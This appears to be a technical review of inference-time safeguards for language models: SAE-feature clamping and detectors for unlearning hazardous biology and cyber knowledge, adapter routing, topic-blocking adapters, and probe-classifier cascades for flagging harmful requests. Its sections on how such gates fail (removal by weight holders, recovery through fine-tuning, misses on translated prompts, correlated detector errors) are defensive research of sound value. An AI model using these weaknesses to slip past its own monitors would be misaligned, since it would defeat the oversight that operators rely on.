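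SAE training doesn't specify which concepts to find. Each feature gets its label afterwards, usually from another language model that reads the passages where the feature is most active. These labels can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that reliably picked out Italian places but had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors".

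### Finding the features for a forbidden subject

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) looked for features related to biological weapons using a forget set of text on the subject and a retain set of Wikipedia articles. They dropped features that were active on more than a chosen fraction of the retain set's tokens, such as 1%. They then ranked the rest by how often they were active in the forget set and kept the top 10, 20 or 50.

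A retain set sampled from Wikipedia in general contains little biology, so this comparison will select features for ordinary biology along with any for dangerous biology. One feature that Farrell and colleagues examined in detail responds to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection, topics any biology student needs to learn. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) used a retain set of safe biology texts instead.

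### The usual test and the usual rival

Most of this work uses WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Researchers measure general ability with all or part of MMLU.

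Feature blocking is usually compared with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which the WMDP paper introduced. RMU fine-tunes the weights in a few layers to push the activations for hazardous text towards a random direction and keep those for ordinary text unchanged. It needs no detector when the model runs.

### Clamping a feature wherever it is active

Farrell and colleagues tried a simple rule. Whenever a chosen feature is active on a token, in any text, they *clamp* it, meaning they set it to a fixed negative value $-c$. Because the feature contributes $f_i v_i$ to the activation, the result is

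$$h' = h - (f_i + c)\,v_i$$

Clamping a feature is a form of activation steering along that feature's direction. Setting the feature to zero removes only its existing contribution, and this had no noticeable effect on the answers.

Farrell and colleagues tested Gemma 2B, an older model, on a WMDP question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The model chose the right option with more than 99% probability. When they clamped the evolution feature at −20, it chose a wrong option just as confidently. They tested all 24 possible orders of the options, and the clamp made the model answer incorrectly in 19 of them.

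In Gemma 2 2B, clamping several features at once could lower accuracy on WMDP's biology questions about as much as RMU did, but it lowered accuracy on unrelated exam questions more than RMU did. This is probably because the features are also active on occasional words in harmless text, and each activation triggers the clamping.

They also tested whether the direction of the push mattered. In Gemma 2 2B, pushing along a random feature's direction removed much less knowledge. In the older Gemma 2B, a random direction worked just as well, which suggests that the chosen features were useful there mainly as detectors. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of image generators in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*. Features located an unwanted object well, but steering with them gave poorer results than replacing the flagged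 regions.

### A stricter trigger

Khoriaty and colleagues developed two stricter rules for the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Clamp Prime ignores very weak activations, and in its best setting it clamps five features to −300. Refusal Clamp monitors ten features. If any of their activations exceeds 0.05, it sets a different feature, labelled as related to refusal, to −500.

Refusal Clamp lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to guessing, while RMU lowered it to 31.5%. But Refusal Clamp also lowered accuracy on a few MMLU subjects by 3.6 percentage points, and RMU did not. Despite its name, Refusal Clamp may not produce refusals. Clamping a feature to a large negative value should push the model away from whatever the feature represents, and the model wrote gibberish when the researchers attacked the system with adversarial text. The comparison slightly favours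 the new methods, because RMU used Wikipedia rather than safe biology as its retain set.

### One decision for the whole query

Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), which Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, introduced, waits until it has counted the active features across the whole query. It selects features by their average squared activation, keeping those with a high ratio between the forget set and the retain set. From these it takes the ones with the highest scores on the forget set, usually 10 to 20. For a query $x$ of $T$ tokens it then calculates

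$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens with at least one chosen feature active}}{T}$$

and flags the query if $\rho(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Muhamed and colleagues usually set $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of the retain set.

Suppose the share is 0.30 or less in 950 of the retain set's 1,000 passages, so the threshold is 0.30. A 20-token question about a virus activates the chosen features on nine tokens. Its share is 9/20, or 0.45, so DSG clamps the chosen features on every token. A 25-token history question activates them on two tokens, for a share of 0.08, and the model answers as usual. Farrell and colleagues' rule would have clamped the features on both of those tokens. Adding 80 unrelated tokens to the virus question would cut its share to 0.09, and DSG would no longer clamp the features.

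Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile fixes the false positive rate on the retain set at about 5%. If live traffic behaved like the retain set, the first section's example would have 495 wrong flags instead of 99. Muhamed and colleagues prove that this threshold rule is the best possible for a given false positive rate, but the proof assumes that only $\rho(x)$ helps distinguish the two kinds of query.

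The researchers tested DSG on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using only questions the model got right in all 24 orders of the answer choices, so the unmodified model scores 100%. DSG reduced this to 29.6% on biology, compared with 50.0% for RMU and 59.2% for clamping on every activation. All three kept at least 99% of the original MMLU score, because the researchers reported only settings that did. A separate comparison suggests that much of the gain came from deciding for each query whether to clamp. With strong clamping on every input, the model lost the hazardous knowledge, but its MMLU accuracy also fell. Adding the per-query decision kept MMLU accuracy above 99% of the original score.

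### A trained detector on sparse features

*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest system, ARIA, which returns to a trained probe but uses SAE features as its inputs. For each feature at selected layers, ARIA records the share of tokens on which the feature is active, its highest value so far and its highest value in the first 64 tokens of the response. A logistic regression, trained with a penalty that leaves most weights at zero, turns these numbers into a score. Li, Duan and colleagues choose the threshold to give a target false positive rate on retain examples. ARIA updates the score as the model writes and replies "I don't know" once the score crosses the threshold.

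ARIA was tested on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with two small models. Each table cell gives accuracy before any change, then with the feature-based method, then with RMU. The rows use different question sets and scoring rules, so results can only be meaningfully compared within a row.

| Method and model | Hazardous questions | General questions (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal Clamp, Gemma 2 2B | 58.6% / 27.2% / 31.5% | 57.1% / 53.5% / 58.3% |
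| DSG, Gemma 2 2B chat | 100% / 29.6% / 50.0% | 100% / 99.3% / 99.5% |
| ARIA, Gemma 3 1B | 32.2% / 0.0% / 25.7% | 35.9% / 34.5% / 33.4% |
| ARIA, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32.8% / 0.0% / 28.2% | 36.0% / 35.5% / 32.2% |

The gap between ARIA's zero and RMU's 25.7% comes mostly from scoring. A model that has lost the knowledge but still guesses gets about a quarter of the questions right, while "I don't know" is always marked wrong. In Gemma 3, RMU removed nearly everything the test could measure, but the unmodified model scored only about seven points above chance, so there was little to remove.

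ARIA's advantage in these tests is its smaller loss on MMLU. Gemma 3 lost 1.4 points with ARIA, 2.5 with RMU and 12.9 with gradient ascent, an older method that trains the model to make the forget set less likely. If the blocked MMLU questions were of average difficulty, ARIA's losses imply a false positive rate of about 4% in Gemma 3 and 1% in the DeepSeek model.

Similar results are also possible with a larger frozen model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that redirecting Zephyr-7B's activations cut its score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 58.1%.

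### Tests with close neighbours

As with CAST, a steady MMLU score can hide wrongful blocks on questions close to the forbidden subject. In their biology tests, Muhamed and colleagues measured general ability with questions on history, geography, computer science and human aging. A filter that blocked every question about cells or viruses could still do well on these. In one experiment, they chose 20 features only because their labels matched "Biology", and the filter still outperformed RMU. ARIA's test used all of MMLU, but only about 100 of its roughly 14,000 questions cover computer security, so blocking all of them would lower the score by less than one point.

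Muhamed and colleagues ran a harder test, in which a model had to forget the Harry Potter novels but retain knowledge from a fan encyclopedia about them. DSG cut the score for knowledge of the novels from 33.9 to 1.8, and the encyclopedia score rose slightly. RMU barely changed either score. DSG reduced word-for-word recitation of the novels by only 45%.

ARIA's results are mixed when the knowledge to block closely resembles the knowledge to keep. The TOFU benchmark asks about invented authors, some to be forgotten and others to be kept. With ARIA, the overlap between Gemma 3's replies and the correct answers fell from 37.1% to 28.6% for the authors to be forgotten. "I don't know" would share almost no words with a correct answer, so ARIA probably flagged only about a quarter of these questions. ARIA did much better with DeepSeek on a version of TOFU for reasoning models, scoring above 97%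 for forgetting both the answers and the written reasoning.

### Would a plain probe detect as well?

Neither DSG nor ARIA was compared with a plain probe that triggers the same response, so their advantage over weight editing might come from acting only on flagged queries, regardless of the detector used. In other studies that compare readable features with plain probes directly, the probes have mostly done better.

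Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and tested whether adding SAE probes to a choice of five ordinary methods improved performance. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression, usually on 16 or 128 features, chosen because their averages differed most between the two classes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. In ordinary conditions, they picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

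SAE features often did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. In a task that required recognising the phrase "living room", the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A topic filter built on such features could miss a forbidden question asked in another language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) builds a toxicity detector from SAE features and selects them separately for each language.

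DSG and ARIA combine information from many tokens, whereas most of these probes read only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues also tested this difference. When they took each feature's highest value across the prompt, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also let the plain probe combine tokens, using learned weights.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared linear probes with SAE features for detecting harmful intent, which is closer to what a hazard filter must detect. They trained on one set of jailbreaks and tested on others. Plain linear probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data, and a probe with about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the SAE on chat data closed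 about half the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ also did worse than one on the original $h$, so the SAE had apparently discarded useful information.

These plain probes did far better on new data than the ones Wang and colleagues trained. One reason may be that Smith and colleagues included hard negatives, such as a request to count the words in a harmful prompt. They also used SAE features to find and remove formatting differences between their datasets, which probably helped the plain probes too.

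In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), a probe on quantities derived from 50 SAE features separated refused harmful prompts from harmless ones in Gemma 2 2B with an AUROC of 0.788, compared with 0.546 for a single refusal direction. This newer result seems to favour sparse features, but a single direction is a weak baseline, and a linear probe trained on the whole activation would be a stronger one. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that SAEs and linear probes can both fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

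The better argument for SAE features is that they help explain a detector's mistakes. Li, Duan and colleagues traced several of ARIA's false positives to a feature for confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the cybersecurity training examples. The detector had partly learned a style of answering. Even this advantage is limited, because Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws by running a plain probe over a large body of text and looking at the highest-scoring tokens.

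### Is blocking a form of unlearning?

All these papers call their methods unlearning, which raises the same objection as Key Space Detection. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the goal of unlearning as a model that behaves as though it had been retrained without the forgotten data. It divides methods into those that try to remove the knowledge and those that only suppress it, and puts SAE-based editing in the second group.

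Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the original knowledge is still in the weights, and Khoriaty and colleagues say that an attacker who has the weights can easily remove the block. A low WMDP score can't show whether knowledge was blocked or removed, since the model's answers would be marked wrong in both cases. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) makes this point about output tests in general and instead checks whether the missing features can be restored inside the model.

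Editing the weights doesn't guarantee removal either. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression too. Farrell and colleagues cite an analysis in which removing one direction from an RMU model's activations restored a significant part of the lost knowledge. The analysis suggests that RMU partly trains the model to detect hazardous text and then overwrite its own activations, which would make RMU a gate stored in the weights. RMU also skewed one model's answers towards option A, which it chose on 62% of the questions, up from 25% before the edit.

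Muhamed and colleagues tested how well each kind of block survives further training by fine-tuning models on the WMDP biology questions themselves. The RMU model quickly regained accuracy and eventually scored higher than the original model given the same training. When DSG ran on top of the original model, accuracy rose more slowly. With RMU and DSG together, it stayed near 25%. Li, Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned their models further, and accuracy with ARIA stayed at or below 0.25%. In all the tests of DSG and ARIA, the attacker could change the weights but could not switch off the detector.

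That assumption holds for a company that runs the model on its own servers, even if it lets customers fine-tune it. For such a company, a gate has practical advantages over an edit. The company can raise the threshold if too many biology students complain, switch the gate off for a vetted laboratory, or add a new subject without retraining the model. It could also combine the gate with RMU, but would have to accept any damage from the edit.

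If the company publishes the weights, or someone steals them, the gate offers no protection. Only a change to the weights can help, and the results for RMU suggest that a determined attacker may be able to undo even that. Two newer methods use SAE features to guide lasting changes to the weights. *CRISP* (2025) trains the model itself to suppress the chosen features, and *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) uses them to direct fine-tuning.

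Blocking a model's output may not satisfy a demand to delete personal data. European data protection law lets people have their data erased in some cases. Ren and colleagues note that such laws may require strong guarantees of removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to control the model's output. A gate could stop a model from outputting someone's address, but the company would still hold a model that contains it.

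## How can activations choose which adapter answers?

Besides blocking queries, a detector can select an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one task. When a suitable adapter exists, the best selection methods do almost as well as a system given the task in advance. They rely mainly on a separate embedding of the query's text, and methods that use only the model's own activations have done worse in the same tests. None of these methods is designed to detect when no adapter fits. A detector can also block a topic by controlling how strongly the model applies an adapter trained to give useless answers.

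### Low-rank adapters and the routing problem

The most common kind of adapter is the *low-rank adapter* (LoRA). It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a second term to its output:

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

Here $x$ is the activation entering the matrix. $A$ reduces $x$ to $r$ numbers, often 8, and $B$ expands them to the length of the output. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and $r$ is 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 66,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. An adapter has one such pair for every matrix it modifies. Dropping the second term switches the adapter off.

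*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 2,300 public adapters for Llama-2-7B alone. Users rarely say which task their query belongs to, so the system has to infer it. Using every adapter at once is less accurate than using the right one. *HiLoRA* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) merged a pool of adapters into one and tested it on ten tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 65.1% when each task had its own adapter.

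Some organisations also separate adapters for security, training one on each protected dataset and loading only those a user is allowed to access. Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *SEQR*, note that a router trained on all the datasets together could leak information about them, so they look for a routing rule that needs no such training.

### The size of an adapter's output

Their rule relies on an adapter's tendency to produce a larger output for inputs like those it was trained on. The score for adapter $i$ is

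$$s_i = \frac{\lVert B_i A x \rVert - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $\lVert B_i A x \rVert$ is the length of the adapter's output, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that length on the adapter's own training data. The adapter with the highest score is applied. Because $x$ is one of the model's own activations, SEQR makes a separate choice for every token and every adapted matrix.

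Calculating every adapter's full output would be slow, so Fleshman and Van Durme give all the adapters the same random, frozen $A$ and factor each $B_i$ into $Q_i R_i$. Multiplying by $Q_i$ doesn't change a vector's length, so $\lVert R_i A x \rVert$ equals the length of the full output, and $R_i$ is only $r \times r$. With 1,000 adapters of rank 8 and activations of 4,096 numbers, scoring takes about 64,000 operations instead of 66 million.

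Sharing $A$ makes the correction by $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ essential. Without it, an adapter trained to classify encyclopedia entries had the largest average output on all ten datasets tested, so it would have been the usual choice whatever the query was about.

On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, SEQR with the correction achieved 93.5% of the correct adapter's performance on average. Averaging all ten adapters achieved 67.5%. Arrow, an earlier method, compares the activation with a single direction for each adapter. It chose the adapter with the largest output for only 16% of tokens, compared with 10% for random guessing, yet it achieved 90.9%. Finding the largest output may therefore matter less than the theory behind SEQR implies.

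### Similarity to examples of a task

LORAUTER, the method that Dhasade and colleagues propose, doesn't read the model's activations to choose an adapter. It passes the query through a separate, smaller model that turns a text into one list of numbers, called an *embedding*. For each task, it also needs a small set of example questions with answers, at most 200 in their experiments. These examples have two uses. LORAUTER tests the available adapters on them to find the best one for the task, dropping weak candidates early to save computation. It also averages the embeddings of some of the examples to get a task embedding $e_i$. The score for a query with embedding $e_x$ is then

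$$s_i = \cos(e_x, e_i)$$

LORAUTER takes the three closest tasks, converts their scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted outputs of their adapters to the model's.

HiLoRA also starts from a text embedding, but it accounts for how widely the examples of a task are spread. For each adapter, Han and colleagues embed 20 samples of its training data and fit a bell curve in many dimensions (a Gaussian) with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance $\Sigma_i$. The score is the log-likelihood of the query's embedding $z$, divided by the number of dimensions $d$:

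$$s_i = \frac{1}{d} \log \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_i, \Sigma_i)$$

This is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. Twenty samples are far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix, so the fit requires some simplification.

HiLoRA does use the model's activations after it chooses the adapters. It splits each adapter into $r$ pieces, one for each row of $A$. At every token, it keeps about 40% of all the pieces, those whose rows give the largest values when multiplied by $x$.

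### A trained gate

A *gate* learns the choice from examples. In its simplest form it has one weight vector $v_i$ per adapter and scores the model's activation $h$ by

$$s_i = v_i \cdot h$$

This amounts to one linear probe per adapter. Some gates must be retrained whenever the pool of adapters changes. Phatgoose, which Han and colleagues included in their comparison, avoids this by training each adapter's vector separately.

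### Text embeddings against activations

Han and colleagues tested all these kinds of information on the same ten inference tasks with Llama-2-7B. In the first test, five of the tasks had their own adapter in the pool. In the second, the pool held only adapters for other kinds of task, such as translation.

| Method | What it reads | Five tasks have an adapter | No task has an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
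| Each task's own adapter | The task label | 65.1% | 63.1% |
| HiLoRA | Text embedding, then activations | 63.4% | 46.5% |
| HiLoRA, first stage only | Text embedding | 61.9% | 44.2% |
| HiLoRA, second stage only | Activations | 55.8% | 45.0% |
| Phatgoose (trained gate) | Activations | 55.2% | 43.8% |
| Arrow | Activations | 53.9% | 42.3% |
| Average of all adapters | Nothing | 55.4% | 43.6% |

The first row is the *oracle*, a system that is told the task and always has the right adapter. Its two figures should probably be identical because the tasks are the same, so one may be a misprint.

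In the first test, the text embedding improved results by about six percentage points. The methods that read only activations did about as well as averaging all the adapters, which involves no choice between them. In the second test, the gap between the two stages of HiLoRA disappeared. Han and colleagues repeated the second test for nine other groups of tasks. Across all ten groups, the text stage alone did better in seven and the activation stage alone did better in three.

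Dhasade and colleagues found a larger difference with 48 tasks, each with its own adapter for Llama-2-7B. LORAUTER achieved 101.2% of the oracle's performance, compared with 82.5% for Arrow and 74.2% for SpectR, an earlier method that also picks adapters by the size of their output. LORAUTER can exceed 100% because a mixture of three related adapters sometimes does better than the task's own. With only one adapter per query, it achieved 99.0%.

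They then removed the adapter and the example questions for whichever task they were testing. LORAUTER's score fell to 88.4%, but Arrow's hardly changed, at 82.0%. If Arrow had been finding the right adapter, removing that adapter should have lowered its score more.

SpectR's result seems to contradict SEQR's 93.5%, because Fleshman and Van Durme show that the two methods choose the same adapters when both use the corrected scores. Several differences between the tests could explain the discrepancy. Dhasade and colleagues used 48 adapters instead of ten, and averaged the top four with equal weights instead of applying only the best. They also followed SpectR's original settings, which probably did not correct for each adapter's usual output size.

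These comparisons also don't prove that activations lack the necessary information. LORAUTER's text encoder was trained on labelled examples to recognise related texts, whereas Arrow and SpectR use no training beyond that of the adapters. The test prompts also made the task easier for the encoder because they contained explicit instructions, such as to translate or judge sentiment, which ordinary users often leave out. A fairer comparison would use a probe trained on the model's activations for whole queries, with the same examples that the text encoder had. Phatgoose comes closest, but it chooses adapters token by token.

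Routing with a text embedding requires an extra model and examples of each task, but the system can select the adapters once per query. Han and colleagues acknowledge that samples of an adapter's training data may be unavailable or private. Arrow needs only the adapter's weights, while SEQR also needs two summary numbers, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, for each adapter at every matrix it modifies.

### When no adapter fits

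Suppose a system has three adapters, for tax law, Python and medical notes, and a user asks for a poem about the sea. For simplicity, assume each adapter gets one SEQR score for the whole query.

| Adapter | Usual output size (mean ± standard deviation) | Output size on the poem request | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax law | 10 ± 2 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Python | 6 ± 1 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| Medical notes | 8 ± 1.5 | 3.5 | −3.0 |

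All three scores are very low, but SEQR always applies the adapter with the highest score, so the model writes the poem with the tax adapter on. If output sizes follow a bell curve, only about 0.6% of real tax queries would score as low as −2.5. An operator could add a rule that switches off every adapter when no score exceeds −2. The unmodified model would then write the poem, but the rule would also keep the tax adapter from being used on about 2% of real tax queries.

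The operator has to apply this threshold before converting the scores into weights. The usual conversion, called a *softmax*, divides $e^{s_i}$ by the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over all the adapters. In the example, it gives weights of about 51%, 19% and 31%. A query with scores of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 gets the same weights, although it is a normal query for all three adapters. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so the operator can't tell from them that every adapter is a bad match. LORAUTER uses this kind of conversion, so it would need a minimum cosine to recognise an unfamiliar query.

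A threshold that works for three adapters may be too loose for a large pool, because wrong matches add up, as they do with CAST's OR rules. If each of 48 adapters independently accepted 1% of unrelated queries, 38% of unrelated queries would match at least one adapter.

HiLoRA uses a threshold to decide how many adapters to use, but it never rejects them all. If any adapter scores above zero, it keeps only those with positive scores. Otherwise, it takes at least the three best, and more when the best score is very low. In practice, it used one or two adapters for familiar tasks and up to 11 for unfamiliar ones. Zero is an arbitrary boundary for a log-likelihood, since multiplying every embedding by 10 would leave the tasks just as distinct but lower every score by 2.3. An operator who wanted a "none of these" option would have to set the boundary from examples.

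Combining several imperfect adapters can be reasonable if accuracy is the only aim. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, HiLoRA scored 61.6% using adapters for other kinds of task, compared with 48.0% for the tasks' own adapters. But on the inference tasks it scored about 17 points below the oracle and only three above simple averaging. The rival methods in both papers always apply at least one adapter, so the results don't show whether the model would have done better with none. If an operator uses adapters to enforce permissions or to make a model answer in a specialised format, applying the wrong one could easily be worse than applying none.

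### An adapter that blocks a topic

An operator can also train an adapter that makes the model's answers useless and apply it only to forbidden queries. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a system called O3 on this idea in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*. O3 is meant for a company that receives a series of requests to make its model forget something and may not have other data to protect the model's remaining abilities.

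For each request, O3 trains the adapter to answer the forbidden questions with random labels or "I don't know". All the requests share one adapter, so a new request could undo an earlier one. To prevent this, the training penalizes overlap between the old and new columns of $B$, the matrix that produces the adapter's output, which pushes the two sets towards perpendicular directions. In one experiment, accuracy on related material that the model should have kept was 97.0% with the penalty and 21.8% without it.

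The detector reads hidden activations, but they come from RoBERTa-large, a separate and much smaller language model, not from the model that answers. Gao and colleagues adjust RoBERTa for each request using 80% of the forget set. At each of its layers $l$, the score for a query $x$ combines two measures:

$$s_l(x) = D_l(x)^2 - 1000 \times \max_i \cos\big(f_l(x), f_l(x_i)\big)$$

Here $D_l$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the forget set's average activation, $f_l$ is RoBERTa's activation averaged over the tokens, and the $x_i$ are the examples in the forget set. A low score means the query resembles the forget set as a whole, closely matches one of its examples, or both. The factor of 1,000 brings the two measures to a similar scale.

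The detector collects the scores from all the layers into one list, $s(x)$. A standard method for describing a single class of data, the one-class support vector machine, draws a sphere with centre $c$ and radius $R$ around the lists that belong to the forget set. The query's distance from the surface is

$$d(x) = \lVert s(x) - c \rVert - R$$

O3 compares this distance with those typical of the forget set and turns the result into a weight $w$. A query that looks typical gets a weight near 1. If there have been several requests, O3 takes the highest weight that any of their detectors gives. The model then computes

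$$y = Wx + w \cdot BAx$$

so an uncertain query gets a weakened version of the blocking adapter.

### Results over successive requests

Gao and colleagues tested O3 on Llama-2-7B. One series of requests to forget used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The model had to forget 1%, 5% and then 10% of the invented authors. Another series used CLINC150, a collection of short requests to a digital assistant that the model sorts by purpose. The model had to forget how to recognise those about work, then travel, then the home. The table shows accuracy on questions not used to train the adapter, and on related material the model should keep.

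| | TOFU, to forget | TOFU, to keep | CLINC150, to forget | CLINC150, to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | about 90% | 85.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| After request 1 | 14.4% | 85.1% | 14.3% | 98.9% |
| After request 2 | 20.3% | 85.0% | 55.6% | 94.1% |
| After request 3 | 19.7% | 84.9% | 42.4% | 97.8% |

On TOFU, O3 worked well and did little damage to the model's other knowledge. SOGD, a method that edits the model's weights, had a similar result on the authors to forget after the third request (21.7%), but its accuracy on questions about real authors fell from 89.0% to 77.0%, compared with 88.8% for O3. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy on real authors to zero by the second request. The other methods also had retained data to train on, which O3 did not use.

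The CLINC150 results are much weaker. After the second unlearning request, the model still classified more than half of the forbidden queries correctly. A competing method, EUL, brought this share close to zero for all three unlearning requests, but its accuracy on the material it was supposed to retain fell as low as 87.6%.

The detector separated the forgotten TOFU authors from other invented authors with an AUROC between 0.925 and 0.978, and from real authors and general facts with an AUROC of at least 0.95. Reading only RoBERTa's last layer reduced the AUROC for the hardest comparison from 0.925 to 0.756. The AUROC was at least 0.994 for science questions divided by subject, but subjects such as biology and economics are easy to tell apart by their vocabulary.

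### How far the weight controls the adapter

The published formula for the weight doesn't match the description of how O3 works. Gao and colleagues write that a low weight should effectively detach the adapter, and define the weight as

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(1-|p-p'|)}}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are two probabilities calculated from $d(x)$. They are equal for a query at the centre of the forget set's distances and differ by almost 1 for a query far from it. Since the difference can't exceed 1, the exponent is never positive and the weight is never below 0.5. Every query, however unrelated, would therefore get the adapter at half strength or more. Accuracy on unrelated questions barely changed in the tests, so either the software uses a different formula or the adapter does little harm at half strength.

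A simpler rule switches the adapter fully on when $d(x)$ is in the range observed for the forget set, and off otherwise. On the science questions, this rule left accuracy on forbidden material at 38% for the training questions and 42% for new ones, compared with 9% and 14% for the gradual weight. The 38% is puzzling because the simpler rule should switch the adapter on for every training question. Until someone explains it, the comparison is weak evidence that gradual weights are better.

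Like the other gates, O3 leaves the knowledge in the original weights. Its detector also creates a problem for requests to delete personal data, because the company has to keep a record derived from the examples that the model is supposed to forget. The detector needs RoBERTa's activations for those examples to calculate the cosine term.

Gao and colleagues report that O3 needs 5.6% more computation than the methods it was compared with when the model runs. But the extra computation grows as requests accumulate, because every query passes through a separately adjusted copy of RoBERTa for each request.

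## How does a cheap check on every request pass doubtful cases to a stronger classifier?

O3 runs a separate language model on every query, which takes a lot of computation on a busy service. A probe needs very little, but when targeted requests are rare, most of its flags are wrong. In a *cascade*, the probe checks every request, and a slower, more accurate classifier checks only those with doubtful scores. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried such a system on live traffic in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of requests and needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single strong classifier.

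### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them targeted. A probe that catches 90% of targeted requests at a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of them, along with about 1,000 others, so only 8% of its flags are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of requests that are targeted, $c$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

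$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, $f$ matters far more than $c$. Even if the probe caught all 100 targeted requests, only 9% of the requests it flagged would be targeted. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 47%.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the same formula to software that detects break-ins. He imagined a small computer installation that logs a million events a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if the software caught all 20, it would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to alarms at that rate.

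A second classifier then checks only the 1,090 requests that the probe flagged, about 0.1% of the traffic. If it catches 90% of the targeted requests it receives, has a false positive rate of 1%, and makes errors independent of the probe's, it flags 81 targeted requests and 10 others. About 89% of the final flags are correct, but the service now misses 19 targeted requests instead of 10.

| | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
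|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Second classifier alone, on all requests | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Cascade, independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Cascade, second classifier wrong on 20% of the probe's false alarms | 81 | 200 | 29% |
| Cascade, second classifier wrong on all of the probe's false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |

The second classifier is less selective than the probe, and would be useless alone. It helps only because its mistakes are different ones.

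### When both detectors make the same mistakes

The probe and the second classifier are unlikely to make fully independent errors. A biology student's question about how a virus spreads may trigger any detector of weapons requests, so the probe's false alarms will include many requests that are also hard for the second classifier. The last two rows of the table show how quickly the benefit disappears as the errors become less independent.

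Shared mistakes on targeted requests have the opposite effect. If the second classifier misses only requests that the probe also missed, the cascade catches all 90 instead of 81. If it misses only requests that the probe caught, the cascade catches 80. The number caught therefore ranges only from 80 to 90, while the number of wrong flags can range from 0 to 1,000.

A probe is likely to have trouble separating harmful from harmless requests on the same subject. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) compares 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, matched by topic and similar in form. Even when the harmful request in each pair scores higher than its partner, a harmless request in one pair can score higher than a harmful request in another. For example, suppose the harmful and harmless requests score 0.6 and 0.4 in one pair, and 0.9 and 0.7 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful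 0.6 also flags the harmless 0.7. The second classifier has to use information that the probe's score leaves out, or it will make the same errors on these requests.

### Two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues define the cascade with two thresholds on the probe's score $s$:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{do not flag} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{use the second classifier's decision} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

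Requests above $\tau_2$ get no second check, so that threshold must be very high when targeted requests are rare. If a tenth of the probe's 1,000 false alarms scored above $\tau_2$, the service would have 100 wrong flags that the second classifier could not correct. Anthropic's cascades have no upper threshold, so every request above $\tau_1$ goes to the second stage.

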